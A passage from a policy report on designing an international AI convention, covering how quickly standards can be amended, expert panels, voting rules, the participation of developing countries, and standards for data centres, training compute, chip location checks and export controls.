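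Each side explains the delay differently. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), writing for the advocacy group Third World Network in *PABS negotiations extended; legal certainty stressed by developing countries*, largely blame richer countries for refusing to accept a binding contract at the moment of access. In its statement to the Assembly, *WHA79* (2026), the European Union says only that several issues need significant further discussion. In September, negotiators were still working on what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to Ramakrishnan (2026) in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, and some delegations saw no reason to rush.

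Even if the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, that will be two years after it adopted the agreement, and sixty states must then ratify before anything takes effect. The WHO's deadline kept governments negotiating but did not make them agree, so this case is weak support for the deadlines that Villalobos and Maas suggest for AI protocols.

AI negotiators would face a similar exchange, because countries with advanced AI want others to accept safety duties and poorer countries want access to computing power. If the convention could not open for signature until both annexes were ready, either group could hold up the whole treaty. If it opened without them, poorer countries would give up their best bargaining position, and the convention might stay as empty as the climate convention was in its early years. The WHO's members chose to wait, which protects the weaker side but for now leaves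 the world without a pandemic treaty in force.

### A testing standard adopted on 1 January 2028

Suppose an AI convention already exists and its parties adopt a new testing standard on 1 January 2028. They are worried about AI systems that reach a certain score on a biology test. On that day, a system needs at least $1,000 of computing on the task to reach that score. The standard therefore requires developers to safety-test any system set up to spend $1,000 or more on one task, and exempts cheaper settings.

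In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost would fall about 47-fold in 18 months, from $1,000 to about $21.

| Procedure | Date of legal force | Cost of the same score by then |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons annex, if notice goes out at once | 29 June 2028 | $280 |
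| Montreal adjustment, if notice goes out at once | 1 July 2028 | $280 |
| Montreal adjustment, at the pace of 1990 and 1995 | About 1 September 2028 | $180 |
| ICAO annex, at its usual pace | About 1 September 2028 | $180 |
| SOLAS, in exceptional circumstances | 1 July 2029 | $21 |
| Ordinary amendment, at the pace of the 1990 London amendment | February 2030 | $4 |
| SOLAS, under the four-year cycle | 1 January 2032 | Less than 4 cents |

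Under every procedure, systems that worried the drafters would be exempt on the day the standard took effect. The quickest procedures would leave the threshold about four times too high, which a treaty body might accept or correct. After 18 months the threshold would be meaningless. An ordinary amendment that took as long as the Basel amendment would take effect in 2052.

The later rows are calculations rather than forecasts, because nobody knows whether costs will keep falling at this rate for four years. The rate also varies from test to test. In one of Epoch AI's examples, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. That is a 750-fold drop, 16 times what the average rate would give.

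The table also makes the quick procedures look faster than they are, because it counts only the time after adoption. Drafting a standard at ICAO typically takes two years. If the drafters had chosen the figure of $1,000 at the start of that period, the same score would have cost about $6 by the day of the vote. Negotiators would do better to agree on the structure of a standard first and fill in the numbers at the final meeting.

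A treaty legally binds only governments. Companies have to follow its standards once national law requires them to, and in many countries a ministry or parliament must first change the rules.

### Why numbers age faster than outcomes

The $1,000 threshold uses a system's cost as a proxy for what it can do, which is what the drafters care about, because cost is easy to measure. The threshold fails because it stays fixed when the relation between cost and capability changes, and so it no longer identifies the right systems. Training compute thresholds have the same weakness.

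A duty phrased as an outcome keeps its meaning when technology changes. A ban on releasing any system that gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon would apply whether the system costs $1,000 a task or four cents. Alongside its list of chemicals, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. The Salisbury attack in March 2018 therefore breached the convention more than two years before the new listing took effect. The listing added declarations and inspections. The IMO's code for autonomous ships similarly requires the level of safety expected of a conventional ship and leaves much of the method open.

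A drawback of outcome duties is that people argue about what they require. An inspector can check a spending record in an afternoon, but two governments could disagree for years about what "serious help" means. A developer may not know whether it has complied until something goes wrong. Supporters of fixed limits on frontier AI prefer numbers for this reason.

A convention can state the required outcome in its main text, where it might stand for decades, and use numbers in an annex only to decide who must file a report or submit to a test. If those numbers went out of date, some developers would avoid reporting or testing, but all would still have to meet the required outcome.

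Some numbers in a treaty don't go out of date as technology changes. A 72-hour deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on how fast people and offices work, so it would make as much sense in 2035 as in 2028. Drafters can leave such numbers in the main text and keep the quick procedure for those that must change with the technology.

Negotiators can also leave the number out of the treaty. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to make their ships conform to "generally accepted international regulations", without listing them. When the International Maritime Organization changes its rules and most states accept the change, the duty changes too. An AI convention could likewise require parties to use the current version of a named test. The requirement would then change whenever the body that maintains the test updated it. But governments would be promising to follow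 rules they had not seen, so who drafts and votes on those rules would matter a great deal.

### Review dates, expiry clauses and emergency procedures

The quick procedures start only when somebody proposes a change, and a treaty can make that more likely by setting a **review date**. Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to assess their control measures at least every four years, and to convene expert panels at least a year beforehand. Proposals to tighten the limits therefore reached the parties with the evidence already prepared. For AI, four years is too long to wait between reviews of any number tied to cost or compute. The UN's scientific panel on AI already reports every year and could supply the evidence for an annual review.

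A review requires the parties to reconsider a rule but not to change it, so a government that prefers the old number can keep it by blocking agreement. Under an **expiry clause**, the rule lapses on a set date unless the parties renew it, so those who want a rule must propose one that works. But governments that want no rule can then get their way by refusing to renew it. It would be safer to let only the number lapse while the general duty stays in force. In the example above, if the $1,000 threshold expired after a year without a replacement, developers would have to test every system, including the cheap ones, so companies would have a strong interest in a timely update.

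Drafters can also schedule changes in advance, as the Montreal Protocol did for chlorofluorocarbons. An AI annex could divide a cost threshold by 13 each year unless the parties decided otherwise. Such a formula would be better than a fixed number, but it could still be badly wrong, as the science test shows.

**Emergency procedures** in IMO's guidance let the committee depart from the four-year cycle after a serious accident or near miss if similar incidents are likely and the present rules would not prevent them. This saves years, but the 18-month minimum still applies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used SOLAS to adopt new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002. The rules took effect in July 2004, nearly three years after the attacks.

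An emergency rule for a dangerous AI model would have to apply within days to be useful. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows emergency changes that take effect immediately and last thirty days. A universal convention could also let emergency rules take effect immediately, but they would need to last longer. Its parties could confirm a rule through something like an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, which takes effect about eight months after the vote, so a rule that lapsed after thirty days would leave a gap of about seven months. Emergency rules that last most of a year would give a technical body a lot of power, and governments would probably ask for a veto.

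## Who would write and negotiate the standards

Under a quick amendment procedure, parliaments no longer ratify each change, so power shifts from them to the people who draft and vote on the text. Before joining, governments will want to know who those people are. Under the ozone treaty, governments have regularly turned expert advice into decisions for decades, and the Council of Europe's talks are the best evidence of how governments bargain over AI.

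### From proposal to vote

Suppose a party to an AI convention wants a standard test of whether a model can break into computer networks without human help. The Montreal Protocol's calendar gives an idea of what might happen next. UNEP's *TEAP Primer*, a guide for new delegates from the UN Environment Programme, describes the yearly procedure for countries that want to keep using methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying pesticide, where they have no substitute:

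1. **Request.** The government sends its case to the secretariat by 24 January.
2. **Expert review.** A committee of about 20 specialists publishes its first recommendations, normally in May.
3. **Discussion.** A working group open to all parties debates them in June or July, and the government can send the committee more information.
4. **Second review.** The committee issues its final recommendations.
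5. **Decision.** The parties decide at their annual meeting towards the end of the year.

Only a party can start this process, so a company or campaign group must persuade a government to act for it. A request that arrives in February normally waits until the following year, though emergencies have a separate route.

Proposals to tighten a limit also need six months' notice. If an AI convention copied both rules and met each November, governments would have to submit their proposals by May, just as the experts published their report. A government that wanted to read the report first would probably miss that year's vote.

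An AI test would also take more drafting than a limit on a chemical. Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol mostly change dates and percentages, which delegates can settle in a week. A test of hacking ability needs a set of tasks, a scoring method, a time limit and rules on which tools the model may use. A standing technical committee would have to write all this, unless the parties adopted a text from a national safety institute or a body such as ISO. Either way, the standard would be nearly finished before most governments saw it.

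If the parties to the Montreal Protocol cannot reach consensus, they can vote. The parties to the climate convention never agreed on a voting rule, so they take most decisions by consensus, and a few determined governments can hold up a decision. Negotiators of an AI convention would be wise to put the voting rule in the treaty itself, because once the conference has started work, any government that benefits from consensus can block a change to majority voting.

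### The ozone treaty's expert panels

Three panels advise the parties to the Montreal Protocol. One covers the science of the ozone layer, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) examines whether substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals exist and what they cost. TEAP is the closest model for AI because it reports every year and answers specific questions from the parties.

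UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* sets the panel's size at 18 to 22 members, with a goal of drawing about half from developing countries. Governments nominate members, and the annual meeting appoints them for up to four years. They serve as individuals, take no instructions from a government or employer, and may not currently represent a party. Five specialised committees do much of the panel's work. The experts write their reports by consensus and must include minority views. They meet in private, but anyone may send them information, and the public can comment on the final reports.

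TEAP's terms of reference bar it from recommending policy, but its advice can come close. If a party reports a new chemical that might damage the ozone layer, the science panel estimates the damage. TEAP then examines how widely industry might use the chemical and suggests what the parties could do about it. Both panels report to the next annual meeting. An AI convention could use the same procedure for dangers its drafters did not foresee. Any party could report an unexpected ability in a new model, and experts would have to assess it by a fixed date.

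None of the existing expert panels on AI advises the parties to a treaty. The UN's panel reports yearly and does not prescribe policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has an advisory panel whose members were nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations. The countries listed include China but not the United States. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the report endorses no policy.

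Researchers disagree about what such a panel should cover. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation that it report on AI's benefits as well as its risks, to interest more governments, and that it involve policymakers as the UN's climate panel does. Others want the national AI safety institutes to write joint reports focused on the risks of advanced models. A convention could use both kinds of report, since the broad one would help keep poorer countries engaged and the annual vote on a hacking test would depend on the narrow one.

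### What AI companies would have to disclose

The ozone panels can use data that governments must supply. Article 7 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires each party to report, within nine months of the end of each year, how much of every listed chemical it produced, imported and exported that year. Scientists can also measure the gases in the air, but nobody can measure the abilities of an unreleased AI model from outside the company that built it.

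To keep the hacking test current, an AI panel would need several kinds of evidence from companies:

- their own test results, including those for models they use only internally;
- the computing power and money that a model needs to reach a given score;
- reports of serious incidents and near misses;
- enough access to the models to repeat the tests.

The convention would have to require each party to collect this evidence, because a panel of volunteers cannot compel a company to hand it over. Commercial secrecy would still be a problem. TEAP's members must disclose their interests every year. They may withhold confidential commercial or security information, but must then declare that they have done so and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. In AI, that rule would exclude many of the people who know most about the newest models, because their employers keep that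 knowledge secret. Without the rule, a company's employee could influence the panel by citing evidence that nobody else could check.

Companies could instead give confidential results to their national safety institute, which would share them with the panel under a duty of secrecy. That would protect trade secrets, but it would leave the panel dependent on the few governments that host frontier developers, and those governments would also vote on the standard.

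### How governments bargained over the Council of Europe's convention

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study for the think tank Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), gives the fullest account of an AI treaty negotiation. It draws on official documents and seven interviews, including two with members of the negotiating committee's leadership and one each with representatives of the European Commission, civil society and business. Because there were so few interviews, the account is more reliable on what governments conceded than on why they conceded it.

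All 46 member states of the Council of Europe had a vote. Observer states such as the United States, Canada and Japan could speak but not vote. Another 68 people from civil society, universities and industry attended in some form. In practice, the European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations. The committee received its mandate in June 2022, but the Commission deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave it instructions in November. Serious bargaining began in spring 2023 and ended in March 2024, so the treaty took about a year to write once the main negotiators were ready.

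The Commission and the United States agreed that the duties should be flexible enough to attract many countries, but disagreed about who and what the treaty should cover.

| Issue | European Commission | United States | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Covered unless a state opts out | Covered only if a state opts in | Each state chooses how to address private activity, and must declare its choice |
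| National security | Exempt | Covered | Exempt, on the understanding that states respect international law |

Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position on companies. US officials had executive orders that applied to federal agencies, but no law from Congress to regulate private AI. The Commission similarly lacked authority over national security, which EU member states control themselves. The United States wanted security covered partly because countries such as China would then have to accept limits on how their security services used AI in order to join.

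Each side thus won an exemption on the issue where its own law gave it the least room to compromise. Campaign groups objected that companies cause most of the risks to human rights, and that governments could use the security exemption to cover abuses. The other governments accepted weaker rules on companies in return for American participation, but the United States has so far only signed the treaty, and Hoxtell considers ratification under President Trump highly unlikely.

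A convention with annual standards would face this problem every year. Delegates need instructions before they can vote, and the Commission's took months to arrive. Governments would have to give their delegates a standing mandate for routine updates, or the conference would keep postponing votes while ministries decided on their positions.

The governments also kept everyone else out of the group that drafted the text. They argued that a closed group would work faster and that, after earlier leaks, officials would speak more openly in it. Campaign groups could comment on some drafts but had little time, and could not show the drafting group's papers to their own members. They still won some changes, including a duty on states to assess AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Closed drafting saved time, but it excluded the people most likely to notice how wide the exemptions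 were.

### Majority votes and consent

Supporters of majority voting point out that under unanimity, a single government could keep an outdated standard in place. Opponents reply that a government should not have to follow a rule it voted against, particularly one that its parliament never saw. Both arguments apply to adjustments under the Montreal Protocol, which governments cannot opt out of.

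The protocol's founders first tried to solve this by giving more weight to the countries with the most at stake. The original rule required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, so the largest users, then mainly rich countries, could together block a change. The 1990 London amendment, published by UNEP, replaced that condition with today's double majority, one among developing countries and one among the others.

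Suppose that an AI convention has 190 parties, that 140 of them are developing countries, and that all of them vote. A two-thirds majority is 127 votes, so the developing countries could pass a standard without any votes from rich countries. A double majority would also require 26 votes from the other 50. Any 25 of those countries could then block a standard, as could 70 developing countries.

This protects both groups, but not the United States or China, each of which would have one vote in its group. China counts as a developing country under the ozone treaty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of past security agreements, leaves open how an AI institution should balance worldwide representation with the interests of the leading AI nations. Weighting votes by computing power would bring back the kind of veto that the ozone treaty abandoned after three years.

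The best voting rule probably depends on the subject. A double majority suits standards on trade or labour, which affect every country. A test for frontier models needs the consent of the few governments that can make developers run it, however many others vote in favour.

Even with fair voting, countries with more experts would have more influence over the drafting. A government with forty AI specialists can propose detailed changes to a draft, while one with a single delegate for all digital subjects can do little more than accept or reject it. Technical work can favour some countries even when half the seats go to developing ones, as TEAP's rules show. The panel works only in English, and its members volunteer their time to write, model and answer questions. Employers in rich countries can more easily spare staff for this work.

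### Developing countries in AI negotiations

Few developing countries have helped to write international AI rules. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) identifies five that took part in the Council of Europe's talks, all in Latin America: Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. None had signed the resulting convention by July 2025, though Uruguay signed that September. So taking part in talks does not guarantee that a country will join, particularly when two much larger powers control the agenda.

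The UN's 2024 count of seven AI initiatives also shows how narrow participation is: only seven countries belonged to all of them.

Developing countries have their own positions on AI. The African Union's AI strategy, adopted in 2024, covers risks that are often secondary in European and American texts, such as electronic waste, pressure on water supplies and the loss of local knowledge. In April 2025, 49 of the union's 55 members endorsed a declaration on AI. Okolo and Raji argue that inclusion means helping to start an agreement rather than being invited to sign it afterwards.

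**Funding** is the most important remedy, because votes and seats are of little use to a government without experts. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays the agreed extra costs that developing countries incur in complying. Richer parties contribute according to the UN's scale for sharing costs, and richer and developing countries have balanced representation on the committee that runs the fund. TEAP estimates every three years how much the fund will need. In 2022, the parties agreed the terms of its study for 2024–2026, according to the research institute IISD. If a developing country notifies the secretariat that it cannot comply because promised money or technology has not arrived, non-compliance procedures against it pause until the parties have considered the case.

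An AI fund would have to help countries take part in writing the standards as well as comply with them. Travel grants would help delegates attend, but governments would also need salaried specialists and laboratories to run the tests. The World Internet Conference notes that the UN has so far explored mainly voluntary ways to finance AI skills and infrastructure. Voluntary funding is hard to plan around because a government cannot hire engineers for five years on a donation that may not be renewed.

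**Regional seats** would let one well-prepared expert follow a technical committee for many countries. Africa's broad agreement on its declaration suggests this could work there. Asia has no comparable continent-wide body for AI, and its governments range from frontier AI powers to countries with almost no AI industry, so a single seat could hardly represent them all. Quotas can also be hard to fill. Okolo and Raji describe how companies in rich countries attract AI researchers with higher pay and better equipment, which leaves fewer specialists for governments elsewhere to nominate.

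Double majorities cost nothing and give poorer countries bargaining power at the end of the process. They work best alongside the other two remedies, because a group that can only block a finished text will tend to use its votes to delay.

### Company influence on the drafting

Companies will influence AI standards whether or not they have seats on the committees, because they employ most of the specialists. The ozone treaty allows industry employees on the committees of its technical panel, TEAP, and relies on them to disclose their interests. UNEP's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members* contains a declaration by one committee co-chair, a senior manager at the Japanese firm AGC. AGC makes hydrofluorocarbons, which the treaty restricts, and also newer chemicals that can replace them. Someone in that position knows whether a substitute works in practice, but their employer may profit from the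 advice they give.

TEAP's rules allow strong opinions and past interests, but members must disclose current jobs, shares and patents. If a member with a conflict will not step aside, three-quarters of the panel can exclude that person from the subject. These rules work when the panel has enough experts without a stake. But only a handful of companies have built frontier AI models, and many independent researchers depend on those companies for access. An AI panel could let company experts give evidence and check the text for errors, but leave the scoring method and pass mark to people the companies do not pay.

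Companies were surprisingly quiet in the Council of Europe's talks. Meta, Microsoft, IBM and others attended, but considerably fewer businesses took part after July 2023, when the committee released a consolidated draft. By then companies could see that the treaty would contain general principles and place no new duties directly on them. American firms expected no new rules from it, and firms in the EU would have to follow the AI Act anyway.

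The companies' silence is weak evidence that they would stay out of later talks. They had little to oppose, partly because the US government was already arguing against binding rules for the private sector. They would have much stronger reasons to lobby, both in national capitals and at the conference, if a test could delay the release of a profitable model.

### Trading access to chips for safety duties

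A convention that covers several subjects gives governments more to bargain with. Many countries want advanced chips, and the countries that control the supply want assurances about how buyers will use them. The researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of technical methods for checking compliance. An agreement on this model would offer chips to countries that accepted safety rules and checks on their data centres, much as the nuclear treaty offers peaceful nuclear technology to countries that accept inspections.

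*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, cites the ozone treaty as a precedent because financial help and shared technology made it attractive to developing countries. It also notes that the ozone talks had clear scientific agreement and identifiable substitutes for the harmful chemicals. By contrast, there may be no safe substitute for an AI model that fails its test.

Such a trade would probably bring in many countries but do little about the most dangerous models. Most governments that lack chips have no frontier developer, so their safety duties would mainly concern the data centres they host. China is the important exception because it has frontier developers and wants better chips, but it is also the country Washington is least willing to sell them to.

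The exchange would also be hard to keep in balance, because a buyer receives its chips once but must follow the safety rules for years, and the seller cannot easily take the chips back. Delivering the chips in yearly instalments would help, and could follow the same cycle as the standards. Sellers would still need a way to see how buyers used the chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the technical tools many such proposals depend on are not yet reliable enough.

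Governments can also link too many subjects. The pandemic agreement still lacks its annex because neither side wants to give up its bargaining position. An AI convention could limit that risk by tying chip access to a few specific duties, such as reporting incidents, and letting the other standards go ahead separately.

### A small group first, or every country from the start

A small group can usually finish a text sooner, but the countries it leaves out may never join. The most relevant example is the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention, the first treaty on cybercrime. Countries outside Europe could join, and Meyer, in *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024), counted 76 parties, but China, Egypt, India, Indonesia and Russia were not among them. Meyer explains that states generally want to help write the treaties they are expected to follow. Governments eventually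 started again at the UN and agreed on a second cybercrime treaty in 2024.

Hoxtell, relying on an interview with a civil society representative, offers a less sympathetic explanation: states that dislike strict rules start a parallel process at the UN to weaken them. Both explanations are plausible, but for different countries. India had no part in drafting the Budapest Convention. Russia was a member of the Council of Europe at the time, so the chance to take part in the negotiations was clearly not enough to win its support.

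The Council of Europe's AI convention could follow the same course. In the GPPi policy brief *Anchoring Global AI Governance* (2025), Hoxtell warns that the absence of China, India, Russia and most of the Global South from the talks could damage the treaty's legitimacy outside Europe. Countries that join later will have an equal vote, but the first parties will already have designed the Conference of the Parties and its procedures. The EU is likely to have the most influence over that design because it is the only party to have ratified so far.

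A universal negotiation would avoid that problem. The World Internet Conference favours a framework centred on the UN, because AI's risks cross borders and no country can escape them by regulating alone. However, Hoxtell doubts that talks among countries with such different political systems will produce meaningful regulation soon. The Council of Europe's negotiations required large concessions even though the governments involved had broadly similar values.

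The ozone treaty grew from a small group to universal membership partly because its founders were willing to change the terms. The London meeting of 1990 replaced the voting rule that favoured the largest users and created the fund. Developing countries also had ten extra years to meet the main limits. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol's restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out were another reason to join, but the newcomers also received money and a real share of the votes, whereas the Budapest Convention offered later members a finished text.

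The founders of an AI convention could commit in advance to something similar, with a treaty that required them to renegotiate the voting rule and the funding once, say, sixty countries had joined. That would let the first members begin work on a hacking test within a year or two, and a government that joined later would know that it could still change how the parties approved the next test.

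## Standards for chips and computing power

An inspector can count more in computing power than in any of the other three areas. The chips that train a frontier model fill buildings that can use as much electricity as a city, and few companies make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands alone supplies the machines that print their finest circuits. A rule that covered these three companies would affect most new AI chips.

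In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) prefer tracking chips to tracking other inputs because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that they are easy to hide.

Chips are easiest to count as they leave the factory. They may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is a chance to divert them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) lists university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia among the likely routes.

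A convention could base four standards on chips, and negotiators could start from thresholds in existing laws. Several of these thresholds use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

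| Standard | Unit | Possible threshold | Part that needs regular revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of large data centres | Total TPP at one site or at linked sites | 12 million, from a US export rule of November 2026 | The threshold, as chips get faster |
| Reports of very large training runs | Operations used to train a model (FLOP) | 10²⁵, from the EU's AI Act | The threshold, as methods improve and runs grow |
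| Security and location features | Each chip above a set performance | A location check at fixed intervals | The list of chips and the security requirements |
| Export rules | TPP of each chip, or of a buyer's whole order | 4,800 per chip, from US rules since 2022 | The performance figures, and any loopholes that designers find |

### Registering large data centres

A register would require each party to list the data centres above a certain size on its territory, with their owners, locations and capacity, and to update the list every year. Twelve million TPP (total processing performance) is about 760 H200 chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the US rule also counts capacity across "linked data centers", which are sites that share work over a network as a single system. Without a clause like this, a company could stay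 off the register by dividing its chips among several buildings.

Baker and colleagues would set the threshold higher, at thousands of high-end chips under one owner, and suggest that hundreds of thousands might be more practical. A fixed TPP figure would cover ever smaller sites as chips improve. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold that takes 760 H200s. Unless the parties raised the figure, the register would gradually come to include many ordinary companies' server rooms.

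The EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy and water use to a European database each year. The database does not record AI chips, but it shows that operators can manage annual reporting.

Data centre owners will care less about keeping a register secret than about keeping their models secret. Baker and colleagues consider a list of data centres much less sensitive than information about what runs in them. A hostile state could use the list to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

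### Reporting very large training runs

A reporting standard would require developers to tell their national authority about any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and perhaps to supply its safety test results. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that they will. California's law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also required reports above 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

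An authority can estimate training compute from four figures:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

At 40 percent of peak speed, about 3,250 H200s would perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. A data centre just large enough for the register would need nearly 13 months at the same percentage of peak speed. An authority could therefore use the register to identify in advance which sites could cross the reporting threshold within a year.

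It is less clear whether the parties should raise or lower the threshold over time. One reason to lower it is that better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. But the largest runs keep growing, and unless the threshold rises, it would eventually cover hundreds of unremarkable models. Baker and colleagues would raise it as the frontier advances. They doubt that any rule can keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely, and think oversight should give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Governments would then need other protection against what older or smaller models can do.

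The EU can make such changes quickly. The Commission can amend the 10²⁵ figure, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. This is close to tacit acceptance, but the 27 countries involved already share a legislature.

Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does after training, even though a developer can get better results from the same model by letting it compute for longer on each task.

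### Security and location features on chips

A third standard would require that chips above a set performance level have a roughly verifiable location. In the most discussed method, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies over fibre within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The check can show that a chip sold to a company in Frankfurt is not in Shanghai, though it cannot give the chip's address.

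Tavenner reports that three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five ways of checking for diverted chips: physical inspections, inspections by post, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. A good method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals, a form of geolocation, met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. They warn that timed signals have serious limitations, and still want inspectors to follow up on suspicious results.

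IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-based system for verifying chips' locations would probably cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Its weak point is the secret key that identifies each chip, because someone who holds the chip might extract the key and use it to answer location checks from elsewhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by tiny differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognised up to 100 percent of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

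The chip industry has given mixed accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in a US bill, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

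The Chip Security Act shows what an international standard might look like. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose among options that include timed signals and "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman objects that a company could move smuggled chips before an audit it expected, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. By 9 December 2026 the House had added the act to its final version of the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), but Congress had not yet passed it.

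An authority has to know who is using a chip as well as where it is. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for a firm with ties to China. Even a perfect location check would not distinguish between these two cases.

### Export controls and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments have revised export rules on computers regularly for decades. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states with a small office in Vienna, has kept common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses since 1996. Members propose changes during the year and adopt them by consensus, normally at a meeting each December. The arrangement is not a treaty. Each government writes the lists into its own law and decides whether to allow each sale.

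Its threshold for computers is good evidence that states can keep a technical limit up to date. In 2006 the list covered computers above 0.75 weighted teraflops, a measure of peak speed. Members raised the threshold several times, to 70 by 2023, so that exporters did not need licences for machines that had become ordinary.

Consensus has worked less well for adding new technologies to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists. Russia is a member, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 it has been able to block changes that Western members want. In 2024 the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and others began to adopt matching national controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking outside the arrangement. China has never been a member, so the lists cannot serve as a common standard for the two leading AI powers.

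**US controls** change faster than any treaty could. The Commerce Department filed its latest rule on 16 November 2026 and it took effect three days later, with public comments to follow until 19 January 2027. The rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has two main parts:

- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.
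- Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the seller reports certain details.

The first part closes much of a gap that dates from 2009, when the department decided that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could therefore legally rent them in another country.

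The 2022 US export controls show how quickly companies adapt to numerical limits. The controls covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Within weeks, Nvidia offered a version of one of its chips for China with slower connections but the same processing speed. The Commerce Department removed the connection limit a year later.

Other changes had little to do with technology. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the system, and formally repealed it in the November 2026 rule. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Congress is now moving towards tighter controls. The AI Overwatch Act, also in the House's defence bill, aims to block sales to China of chips as capable as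 Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months. An international standard modelled on US rules at any point in these two years would soon have differed from them.

**China** controls both its rare earth exports and its companies' chip purchases. In October 2025 Beijing announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with case-by-case review for those used in the most advanced chips. A month later it suspended the rules for a year as part of a truce with Washington, but it kept an earlier licensing system for seven rare earths. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

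A common export standard could hardly include a list of forbidden destinations, because one of the parties would be on that list. It could set duties for sellers, such as checking who owns the buyer, keeping records and reporting large transfers to the importing country's register. The US rule already requires the ownership check. Baker and colleagues argue that if sellers could also show how buyers used the chips, governments might be able to replace bans on whole countries with narrower limits.

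### Checking how data centres use their chips

A party that wanted to break the rules could lie about its training runs or hide them. Baker and colleagues, who drew on 18 interviews with experts, divide the work of catching it into four tasks:

1. Check that a data centre really did the work it declared.
2. Check that the declared work follows the rules, for example by testing the model.
3. Check that known data centres did no other large-scale work.
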